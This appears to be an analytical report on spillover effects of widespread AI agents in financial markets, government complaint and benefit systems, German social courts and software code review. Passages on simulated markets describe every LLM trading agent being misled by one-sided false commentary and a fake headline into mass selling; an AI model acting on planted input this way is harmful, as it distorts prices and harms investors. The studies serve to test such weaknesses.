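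The agents' profits come from the people who sell to them. Someone who sells at $100.01 misses out on 99 cents. Buyers and sellers as a group can't profit from trading, and they lose whatever they pay in fees. Any wider benefit must come from more accurate prices, which could, for example, steer investment towards better companies. In the table, prices get more accurate until there are 100 copies, and then the copies start to push the price past the share's value.

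*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models this crowding among investment firms. When profits shrink, the firms spend more on data and better AI, which makes the remaining profits disappear faster.

### A news signal that lost its value

Real share prices provide some evidence of this. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked GPT-4 whether each of about 159,000 headlines was good or bad for a US company's share price. The headlines all appeared after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have remembered what happened next. For overnight news, their strategy bought shares with good headlines when the market opened, bet against shares with bad ones, and closed every position at the end of the day.

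In a backtest from October 2021 to May 2024, this strategy earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs. But it replaced nearly all its holdings every day, both the shares it bought and those it bet against. A cost of 0.2% for opening and closing each position would have taken about 0.38% a day, more than the strategy earned. The signal was also strongest for small companies, where a large order tends to move the price most.

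The strategy's performance fell over time. The table shows its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much the return varies, scaled to a year. The standard errors are approximations added for this report, not figures from the paper, and they assume each day's return is independent of the others.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.1 |
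| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.6 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang think the spread of language models contributed. In their theory, people who use a model to read the news push prices to the right level sooner, which leaves less profit for the next user. Visits to ChatGPT rose from about 152 million in November 2022 to over 1.5 billion a month by the end of 2023.

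The timing fits this explanation less well than it seems to, because more than half of the fall came between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT only launched in November 2022. Lopez-Lira and Tang point out that hedge funds had begun to adopt generative AI earlier that year, but it seems unlikely that the funds had already removed so much of the profit. The researchers acknowledge that changing market conditions could also explain the fall. Chance could explain at least part of it, since the first and last figures differ by only about two standard errors. The decline was less clear for news released during trading hours.

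Outages at major AI providers could provide a sharper test, because they would work like the "off" periods of a switchback experiment. If language models are correcting prices, the signal should be more profitable on days when a major provider is down.

Whatever caused the decline, the 2021 backtest predicted 2024 profits poorly. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) likewise found that models can beat the market, but not reliably when they work on their own.

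### Better prices in a simulated market

Traders' profits and the accuracy of prices can move in opposite directions, so *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy directly, in a simulated market for a single share over 100 rounds. The share was worth $100 at first, $120 from round 33 and $90 from round 66.

The market had three kinds of participants. Language-model agents saw the recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a slightly noisy signal of the share's value. Noise traders bought and sold at random. A market maker was always ready to trade, at prices 0.5% apart. After each round, the price changed according to the rule

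new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders,

where a larger δ means that orders move the price more.

With all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the share's value as language models replaced noise traders. When all the traders were language models, the average error was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a given amount of mispricing.

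The price rule explains why a larger share of agents helps. Suppose δ is 0.2 and each agent buys 1.5 shares for every dollar by which the share is underpriced. If all the traders are agents, they close 30% of the gap each round, and a $20 gap shrinks to $3.40 after five rounds. If only a fifth are agents, they close 6% each round, and the gap is still $14.70 after five rounds. Acting alike is useful here because the agents all push the price in the right direction.

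This result has two limits. The agents were nearly told the right answer, so the simulation tests whether they act on good information, not whether they can find it. Also, in the earlier example, 150 copies pushed the price past the share's value. Adding agents can't do that by itself here, because the rule divides orders by the number of traders.

### When every agent reads the same false commentary

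Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version the commentary was mixed, and the agents still priced the share better than noise traders did. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the value signal was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. An agent that believed this would value a $120 share at about $92–96 and so sell it at $100, when it should buy.

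With the false commentary, prices became less accurate as the proportion of agents among the traders rose. When all the traders were agents, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's moved the price towards the share's true value. With mixed commentary, the figure was 100% for all three.

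Testing one agent would show that the commentary fools it, but not how prices would be affected. The test could also mislead about how easy the mistake would be to notice. A lone agent that sells a share worth $120 for $100 loses $20 when the price recovers. If every agent sells, the price falls, and selling looks like a good decision until someone else corrects the price.

In a real market, investors who hadn't read the commentary, or didn't believe it, could profit by buying the cheap shares. Nobody in the simulation could do that, because the only other traders bought and sold at random. The commentary was also unusually persistent and one-sided. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when agents dominate a market and all share a false input, but not how often this would happen.

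The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that better models can create riskier markets. The main evidence is a separate test in which seven models responded to 64 market scenarios. Ross and colleagues removed the part of each model's orders that responded to mispricing, and found that the remainder was more similar between more capable models. Averaging many such models would cancel only about half of the variance in this remainder, about as much as averaging two independent models would. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different ones, so using several suppliers may not help much. But seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence for a link with capability is weaker than the reported significance suggests. Each simulated market used only one model, so the researchers didn't test whether mixing models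 makes prices more accurate.

Even when trading agents use a mix of models, most orders may come from one model family. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families, including Mistral. Adding an explanation to an announcement of layoffs raised the Mistral agents' share of orders from 17.5% to 57.4%. The study did not estimate how this shift affected the accuracy of prices.

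Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied crashes in another simulated market. They first measured how three language models reacted to news, and all three sold their whole holding after a single fake headline. When 400 simulated agents behaved this way, the headline crashed the market in every run. Agents also worsened a crash without false news. In a simulation modelled on the brief US market crash of 2010, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and fixed loss limits that didn't depend on the language model prevented both problems.

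People also fall for false news. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The simulations don't show whether a market of human traders would have done better with the same headline.

### A market that struggled to find the price

Agents did worse than people in a study that compared the two. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, with language models in place of his human traders. The experiment used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers, as they do on most stock exchanges.

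Eleven buyers each had a private maximum price, and 11 sellers each had a private minimum. The maximums and minimums both ranged from $0.75 to $3.25. Six buyers would pay $2 or more and six sellers would accept $2 or less, so the traders would gain most from six trades at about $2, though none of them knew this. Each of the five rounds had up to 300 turns. On each turn, a randomly chosen agent could improve on the best offer from its own side or accept the best offer from the other. Each agent could trade once per round.

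The table shows results for the last round, and how far prices typically were from $2 in the first and last rounds. The model results are averages of ten runs.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Distance from $2, round 1 | Distance from $2, round 5 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8% | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
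| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

The models usually improved on the best offer by one cent, and GPT-5.4 rarely accepted an offer until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed. If the best offers to buy and sell start at $1.50 and $2.50, closing the gap in one-cent steps takes about 100 turns. At that pace, a 300-turn round allows only three trades, which is close to the number GPT-5.4 made.

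This patience makes sense for a single trader, who gives up almost nothing and can hope that someone else will close the gap. In a test among people, one such agent might well get better prices than they do. But when all 22 traders wait, many worthwhile trades never happen. More turns would probably have led to more trades, but prices in a slow market are still unreliable until those trades happen. The human figures come from a single group, so they are a rough benchmark.

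The two sets of results are compatible because agents had different tasks in the two markets. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, agents had a signal of the share's value and could always trade with a market maker, so they only had to buy when the price was too low and sell when it was too high. In the double auction, each agent knew only its own limit, and the price had to emerge from offers that other agents would accept. The comparison groups also differed, and language models can do better than traders who act at random but worse than people.

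### What agents trade with real money

There is little public data on real trading by language models. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* cites estimates that algorithms account for 60–80% of US share trading, but these estimates come from papers published in 2011 and 2014 and refer to older kinds of automated trading.

The broker Robinhood (2026) announced in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for AI agents since May, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account, but many are probably requests for data, so the figure is a poor measure of trading volume. Robinhood also announced agents built into its own app. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that these would be available to millions of users. Customers can choose between models from several companies, but one OpenAI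 model is free until the end of the year, so many may choose it. By default, customers have to approve each trade, which could stop agents from all trading at once.

The most detailed record is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, whose company ran the agents. In February and March 2026, customers funded 3,505 accounts, and copies of a single Qwen model traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens with the money. The agents traded about $20 million in 21 days, a tiny amount compared with trading on a stock market.

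On 1 March, 1,544 of the agents bought the same token within an hour. The agents' holdings also became more alike over the three weeks, but the platform regularly eliminated the weakest token, which left fewer to choose from, so holdings would have converged somewhat anyway. The record lists 3,878 "sell cascades", but a cascade required only ten accounts to sell within ten minutes, and the platform averaged about 100 transactions in that time. Most trades took place while other agents were trading in the opposite direction. There was no comparable group of people, or of agents on different models, so nobody can tell how much of the similarity came from the shared model.

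A later system from the same company provides better evidence that a shared input affects what agents buy. It showed agents a list that included the three assets with the largest price rises. Agents chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was similar but wasn't on the list.

Most accounts in this later system used pretend money and traded at live prices without affecting them. Their results are therefore one-agent estimates, like those of a backtest. Even with the advantage of not moving prices, the agents lost money and profited on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders.

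A large broker could measure the effect on prices by randomly choosing, for each company, whether to send news alerts to none, half or all of its customers' agents. It could then compare how quickly prices settled and how much the agents earned. Some money would move from one share to another, which would make the comparison less accurate. The effect would also be too small to detect in companies where the agents did very little of the trading, so the broker would learn most from small companies.

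## Complaints and claims to government: easier for each person, slower for all

When many trading agents buy the same share, its price rises until buying is no longer profitable. Public offices rarely charge more when demand rises, so people wait longer instead. According to an opinion column in Computer Weekly, having an AI agent appeal against a British home's council tax band takes one click and costs about 12p. That gives a householder an almost free chance of a lower bill, but if a million householders appeal, someone has to read all the appeals, and each householder waits longer for a decision.

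### Why a few more requests can cause long waits

Suppose an office has one caseworker, who works 2,000 hours a year and needs an hour on average to handle a request. Requests arrive at random, and the caseworker takes them in order. The load is the share of the caseworker's time that the requests fill. In the standard model of such a queue,

average time from arrival to decision = handling time / (1 − load).

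| Requests a year | Load | Average time (working hours) | Delay that one more request causes each other person | Total delay to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 2 | 7 seconds | 2 hours |
| 1,600 | 80% | 5 | 45 seconds | 20 hours |
| 1,800 | 90% | 10 | 3 minutes | 90 hours |
| 1,900 | 95% | 20 | 12 minutes | 384 hours |

An increase of about 19% in requests, from 1,600 to 1,900, quadruples the average time because the caseworker's spare time shrinks from 400 hours a year to 100.

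No study of individuals could detect a 45-second delay, even though the delays add up to 20 hours. A larger trial wouldn't detect it either. If an agent led 100 more people to file, the average time would rise from 5 hours to 6 hours 40 minutes for both users and non-users. Comparing the two groups would therefore not show the delay, just as it would not show a higher university admission cutoff.

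Longer letters slow the office slightly more than extra letters do. If the office still gets 1,600 requests but each takes 71 minutes to handle, the load is again 95%, and the average time is nearly 24 hours. Cutting staff has a similar effect, even without AI. If the caseworker's hours fall by a tenth, the office loses half of its 400 spare hours and the wait in days doubles.

The exact numbers depend on the model. If every request took exactly an hour, the average would rise from 3 hours to 10.5 instead of from 5 to 20. Real staff may also work faster when requests pile up, and some people give up when waits are long. If an office's load stays above 100%, its backlog and waiting times grow until something changes.

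### Where officials see AI at work

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for public services where this may be happening. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents.

Researchers used a language model with web search to list 2,288 candidate services across 13 areas of government in 12 countries. To stay on the list, a service needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions passed after a human check of each one. Officials themselves attributed the change to AI in 58 of them.

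In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write text with little effort and did everything else by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Officials could have missed some, since a form an agent has filled in looks much like any other. Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42.

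The dataset shows that officials in many countries believe AI is adding to their work. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many separate officials to have made the same mistake. But they kept only the cases in which someone had blamed AI, which weakens their argument. Officials also read similar news, and those with a backlog may find AI a convenient explanation. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures for demand over time.

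One consultation, over a go-kart track that stood to lose its lease, shows how quickly text can pile up. According to RadicalxChange's *building the canals before the flood*, the track's supporters used AI to help them send the council 3,682 submissions, nearly all on the same side. The operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 23 hours, so the 45 days must include a lot of other work or be an exaggeration. The submissions averaged only 94 words, and each probably told the council little that the others hadn't. (AI-written job applications lose value as evidence in a similar way.)

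### German social courts

Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance, publish much better figures. Urgent applications rose 55% in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, according to *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a press release from the Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, an association of judges. Schmitz and colleagues mistakenly give 55% as the rise in caseload at some of these courts in 2025, and report that the courts largely blamed AI.

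Urgent applications, which ask for a provisional decision within weeks, are a small part of the courts' work. The state had 4,888 in 2024, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Anträge auf einstweiligen Rechtsschutz vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). Ordinary suits rose by 9.3%, from 60,671 to 66,308, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). Together, the two types of case rose by about 13%.

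The table compares 2025 with 2024. It also uses Justiz NRW (2026) for the length of suits, the Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026) for the state of Hesse, and Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) for one of North Rhine-Westphalia's eight courts. The last column is a calculation, the year-end backlog divided by the number of cases the courts finished that year.

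| Courts | New cases | Backlog | Average length of finished suits (months) | Time to clear the backlog (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | +19% | +1.9% | 20.0 → 20.7 | 16.8 → 15.9 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia (suits only) | +9% | +4.3% | 16.1 → 15.6 | 14.8 → 16.2 |
| Duisburg | +13% | +4.4% | 14.8 → 13.7 | 11.5 → 13.1 |

These figures don't yet show that the courts have become slower for everyone. The average length of finished suits is a poor guide, because a suit that ended in 2025 after 16 months began before the surge. The last column is more forward-looking, and it got worse in North Rhine-Westphalia but better in Hesse. Hesse had the same number of judges' posts in both years, yet its courts finished 8% more cases in 2025. At the Sozialgericht Detmold, another court in North Rhine-Westphalia, new cases rose by 11% but the backlog shrank by 1.4%, according to its *Geschäftsentwicklung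 des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*.

Staffing explains much of the difference. Duisburg finished 8% fewer cases in 2025, but it had 6% less judge time, so each full-time judge finished only about 2% fewer. Sozialgericht Münster's *Kurz Info zum Jahresbericht 2024* records that North Rhine-Westphalia had planned to cut about a tenth of the judges' posts in its social courts.

A slowdown may still come. In the first quarter of 2026, Hesse's courts received 6,138 new cases, 46% more than a year earlier. If cases kept arriving at that rate and the courts kept to their 2025 pace of about 5,000 finished cases a quarter, the backlog would grow by almost 1,200 cases each quarter.

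Judges in both states also complain that each case takes more work. They have to read and check everything a claimant sends, including invented facts and references to judgments that don't exist. The Hessisches Landessozialgericht reports that claimants often ignore the court's questions or answer them with another long AI-written document. One filing in Schmitz and colleagues' German case ran to more than 4,000 pages.

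### Did AI cause the surges?

Schmitz and colleagues note that demand for some of the services in their data began to rise before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they don't claim that AI caused the increase. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes people's complaints on to banks and credit agencies, received about 280,000 complaints in 2019 and more than 2.7 million in 2024, according to ProPublica. The steep growth there also began before ChatGPT, so an analyst who compared only those two years could credit AI with growth that began for other reasons.

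In Germany, the surge came after a long decline. The social association VdK (2026) calculates that new cases at social courts nationwide fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024. Even a 55% rise brings urgent applications in North Rhine-Westphalia to only about 7,600, compared with 8,569 in 2016. The surge also started too late to date from the release of ChatGPT. Urgent applications in the state fell by 10% in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, and barely changed in 2024. Duisburg's jump began in the second half of 2025. AI could still be the cause if claimants took up chatbots late, or if earlier chatbots weren't good enough.

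Other things besides AI changed too. Hesse's higher social court links the growing number of cases to a weak economy and rising living costs, and blames AI mainly for the extra work per case. Duisburg's court thinks AI caused much of its 53% rise in urgent applications, but its report also describes a run of disputes over support assistants in nurseries, most of them urgent, after a regional authority changed its approval practice. When members of parliament asked about AI-written filings in Germany's other courts, the federal government replied that it had no reliable figures showing a recent increase (Deutscher Bundestag, *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz*, 2026).

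An invented court judgment in a filing is good evidence that a chatbot wrote the text, but much weaker evidence that the claimant would not have filed without a chatbot. Before chatbots, the same person might have sent two handwritten pages.

Still, AI plausibly caused some of the increase. Making requests easier has raised demand before. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study in which a Boston app for requesting city services led to 33% more reports. In Duisburg, urgent applications over basic income support rose by 45% while ordinary suits over the same benefit rose by 1%, and hardship alone would probably have raised both. The Neue Richter*innenvereinigung reports that chatbots sometimes tell people to file an urgent application before they have asked the jobcentre for the benefit. If thousands of people get this advice from the same few chatbots, the result is correlated choice, which would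 look much like the pattern in Duisburg. Nobody has checked whether this explains the Duisburg figures.

### Comparing letters with forms

AI should increase requests most where people previously had to write a lot. Researchers could therefore compare services that require a written argument with those that require only a short form. Suppose letters to one agency rise by 30% and forms by 10%. If the two grew at the same rate before AI, then AI probably accounts for about 20 percentage points of the rise in letters. The true effect could be larger, because chatbots also tell people which forms to fill in.

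Hesse's figures allow a crude version of this comparison, between areas of law. The court says claimants use AI most in disputes over basic income support, where new cases rose by 42%, and over social assistance, where they rose by 32% (a figure that includes asylum seekers' benefits). Pension cases rose by 9% and accident insurance cases didn't rise at all. But a weak economy would also produce the most new disputes in the first two areas, so comparing different procedures for the same benefit would be better.

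Researchers can also compare claimants who have lawyers with those who don't. Both groups face the same economy and changes in the law, but lawyers could already write legal arguments without AI. If claims rose mostly among people without lawyers, that would suggest AI was a cause, provided that lawyers hadn't become harder to find over the same period.

These comparisons would estimate how many requests AI adds, but not how much longer everyone else waits. Two-stage randomisation could estimate the added wait, because each social court serves its own district and has a largely separate queue. A state could randomly assign each district a share (none, a quarter, half or all), then offer an official writing assistant to that share of the district's refused benefit claimants, chosen at random. Comparing the waiting times of people without the offer across districts would measure the spillover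 effect.

Hesse has only seven social courts, which is too few for a precise answer. Municipal offices that handle objections would be better units because there are more of them and they may decide faster. The trial couldn't stop people from using chatbots they already have, so it would measure the effect of additional help, not of AI as a whole.

### Many of the new claims may be valid

A surge in complaints and claims can do good as well as harm. People may be claiming money they were already legally entitled to but had missed because the letter was too hard to write. About 2.3 million of the complaints to the US bureau in 2024 concerned credit reporting, and more than half of those brought relief, such as correcting a mistake in someone's credit record. The bureau's staff also look for patterns in complaints, so one person's complaint can help others who never wrote.

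In Duisburg, about a third of the suits that ended in 2025 succeeded at least in part, but fewer than a fifth of those about basic income did. Lawyers for such cases are scarce. The members of parliament who questioned the German government counted 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law. Judges acknowledge that chatbots can help people who struggle to explain their situation in German.

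The average success rate doesn't show how good the extra claims are. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims and 33% succeed. After people get AI, it receives 1,200 and 30% succeed. Successful claims rise from 330 to 360, so 30 more people get what they are legally entitled to. But only 15% of the 200 extra claims succeed, and the other 170 also take up staff time.

Whether this is worth it depends on how long other people wait and how badly they need a decision. In the office with one caseworker, 300 extra requests delay the original 1,600 people by 15 working hours each. That delay seems acceptable if even 100 of the new claimants receive a benefit they would otherwise have missed. In a court that takes months to decide, the same proportional increase could leave people without rent money for a year.

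Some of the new claims are plainly bad. In a Brazilian case described by Schmitz and colleagues, people applied for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. Others fail because the agent helped its user poorly. For example, chatbots often draft an urgent application for unemployment benefit without mentioning that the claimant must first register as unemployed. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI has improved claimants' chances in the German courts, so an estimate of one agent's effect should count successful claims rather than letters sent.

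### How offices respond

In 56% of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, governments had explicitly responded to the surge, mostly on a small scale. They introduced their own AI tools in 21 cases and made it harder to submit a request in 14. These equilibrium responses belong in the total effect because they also change what happens to people who never used an agent.

Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests because of a wave of AI-written ones. In November 2026, the newspaper taz reported that Germany's state justice ministers wanted measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a fee. People who sue over their benefits in Germany currently pay no court fees. The president of Hesse's higher social court wants to reconsider this, and points out that other courts charge fees but offer legal aid to people who can't afford them.

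Suppose writing a claim takes effort worth €50 to the claimant, and an agent reduces this to €5. The office then introduces a €45 fee to bring the number of claims back down.

| Cost of making a claim | Before AI | AI, no fee | AI and a fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an agent | – | €5 | €50 |
| Without an agent | €50 | €50 | €95 |

The fee returns the agent's users to where they started. Someone who has no agent and a claim worth €80 on average would have filed it before, for a net gain of €30, but now gives up. A trial of the agent that ended before the fee began would miss this loss. In practice, the fee also changes which users are deterred, from mostly people who find writing difficult to mostly people who are short of money.

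Other limits work only against certain kinds of surge. A cap on requests per person doesn't limit their length, and blocking internet addresses, as Japanese authorities did during a consultation, doesn't stop a genuine claimant from sending a long letter. British authorities can already refuse information requests that are vexatious or would cost too much to answer. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that, under official guidance, whether a request is vexatious depends on its burden, motive and value, not on how it was produced. After objections to property valuations rose, the Netherlands stopped intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain types of request.

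More staff would shorten the queue without turning anyone away. At 1,900 requests a year, the one-caseworker office would need 19% more capacity to return to an 80% load, and few offices can expect that much. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that British public bodies are handling more complaints, and longer ones, on the same budgets. In the US, Congress cut the consumer bureau's maximum funding by 46% in 2025, after complaints had reached a record level.

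AI could speed up the reading instead. Reducing the average handling time from 60 minutes to about 50 would also bring the load back to 80%. Hesse's court suggests using AI to pick out the relevant facts in long filings and check their references to earlier judgments. A judge would still have to decide, much like a programmer who reviews AI-written code. Claimants may also write even more once they know a machine will read their filings.

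Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budget forecasts on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. If many more eligible people claim, the government has to find more money, reduce payments or tighten the eligibility rules. With a fixed budget, every pound paid to new claimants would come out of other claimants' payments. This is displacement, as with the hundred applicants for 20 jobs, although the new claimants may be the ones who need the money most.

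Where a government already knows who is eligible, it could pay people without waiting for an application. *When AI floods government services* (2026), an article from the Dutch research organisation TNO, recommends this along with structured forms and digital identity checks. With automatic payment, nobody would have to write or read a letter, and people without an agent would get the money too. But agencies would have to share data, and often parliament would have to change the law. Schmitz and colleagues expect that an office facing a surge will introduce fees and limits first, because those can be in place within weeks.

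## Coding agents: much more code, few more releases

Software teams have to check code before they use it, just as courts have to read whatever claimants send them. Coding agents have greatly increased the amount of code developers write, but the number of finished products has grown much less. This gap doesn't necessarily indicate interference, because a developer working alone could face it too.

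In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. A developer saves a set of changes as a commit and proposes finished work in a pull request, which others can review before merging it into the project. Occasionally, the developers package the project's code as a numbered release.

The researchers combined public records of this work with Microsoft's data on who used its coding tools. The table shows how much developers' output had risen 21–30 weeks after they started using each kind of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task and return a pull request.

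| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

Adding up the rows gives the paper's headline figures of about 180% more commits and 30% more releases. The release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish releases. Without these agents, commits rose by 145%, still almost five times the rise in releases.

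Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI without the researchers knowing. A little of the gain may come from developers adopting tools when they are busy, since commits also stayed 23% higher after developers adopted Docker, a non-AI tool.

The percentages are averages across developers, and the least active developers gained the most. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. When each quarter is weighted by its previous output, the total increase is only about 70%. The release figure covers only people who had made a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, who were between 7% and 25% of adopters depending on the tool. It therefore misses anyone who used an agent to finish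 a first product.

### Three possible causes

Suppose a developer working alone spends ten hours writing each release and 30 hours testing it. An agent cuts the writing to one hour. Each release now takes 31 hours instead of 40, so the developer makes 29% more releases despite writing ten times as fast. The bottleneck is the developer's own testing, which other people's agents don't affect, so a one-agent estimate of the effect on releases would be correct however many developers used agents. It would be a mistake to measure the increase in code and assume that releases rise equally fast.

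Competition for reviewers is different. If a project's maintainers can review only a fixed number of changes, a contributor who sends more with an agent takes reviews from the others. This advantage disappears once everyone has an agent, as it did for the hundred job applicants. (If the maintainers review everything in order instead, everyone waits longer, as at a public office.)

Products can also compete for users' attention. A developer who publishes twice as many apps may win downloads from other developers, but if every developer doubles their output, total downloads may not change.

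| Cause | Effect on one user | Effect on people without an agent | Gain when everyone has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck in own work | Few extra releases | None | Same as for one user |
| Shared reviewers | More changes accepted | Fewer accepted, or longer waits | Smaller than for one user |
| Limited attention | More downloads | Fewer downloads | Smaller than for one user |

Only shared reviewers and limited attention involve interference.

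Demirer and colleagues favour the bottleneck, and fit a model of it to the autocomplete results. In the model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with a fixed amount of human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor g, the fitted model implies that output at the next stage grows by a factor h, where

1/h³ = 0.25 + 0.75/g³.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives increases of 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases, close to the figures in the table. In this model, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they also help with later stages.

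The good fit doesn't show whose effort is scarce, because the same curve could arise if the scarce hours belonged to reviewers whom many developers share. The date of the autocomplete data is better evidence for a bottleneck. Those developers adopted the tool in 2022, before AI coding tools were widespread, so other people's AI-written code can't have taken up much of the reviewers' time, yet releases rose by only 10%.

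For the agents adopted in 2025, the comparison can't separate the two possible causes of the small rise in releases. If other people's agents overloaded reviewers that year, they slowed the adopters but not the comparison developers, whose data come from 2024. The estimate therefore includes any such slowdown, which an ordinary trial would miss.

### Reviewing at one company

He, Agarwal and colleagues (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026) studied code review directly at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, though this measure misses defects not yet found.

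AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. In their main estimate, AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Other methods gave average gains after adoption of 14% to 42%, and the lowest estimates were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

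| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The company kept up largely by letting changes skip human review. Changes that got written comments took longer than they had before the surge, when the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

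Competition for reviewers would produce longer waits like these, but the trend comes from one company, with nothing to compare it to. He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than the same author's other changes in the same month. A shared queue would delay both kinds of change, so this difference doesn't measure interference either.

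Interference could also inflate the estimated gain in output. If colleagues without AI wrote less because they spent more time reviewing, the comparison would count their lost output as a benefit of AI. An ordinary trial of the French job counselling would have had the same flaw. Another error makes the gain look too small, because 36 of the 113 developers whom the researchers classed as never using AI had submitted at least one change that the company labelled as AI-written.

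The company could have measured the spillover by using two-stage randomisation across teams with separate reviewers and comparing how long changes from people without an agent waited for review in each team.

### Open-source maintainers

Anyone can propose changes to an open-source project, but usually only a few maintainers can accept them. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), Xu, Medappa and colleagues studied Microsoft's open-source projects after an early version of the Copilot coding tool appeared in 2021. They compared projects in the programming languages Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. The least active contributors submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own.

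This looks like a spillover from occasional contributors to core developers, but the extra reviewing alone doesn't easily explain the drop in coding. If each review took as long as before, 6.5% more reviewing would cut coding time by 19% only for someone who already spent three quarters of their time on reviews. Core developers could use Copilot too, so the drop may partly reflect changes in how they worked.

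Other evidence suggests that AI-written code hasn't kept other code from being reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, the same share as before coding agents spread. Those contributors may still have waited longer for review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their data got no review at all, which limits how much reviewer time they can take.

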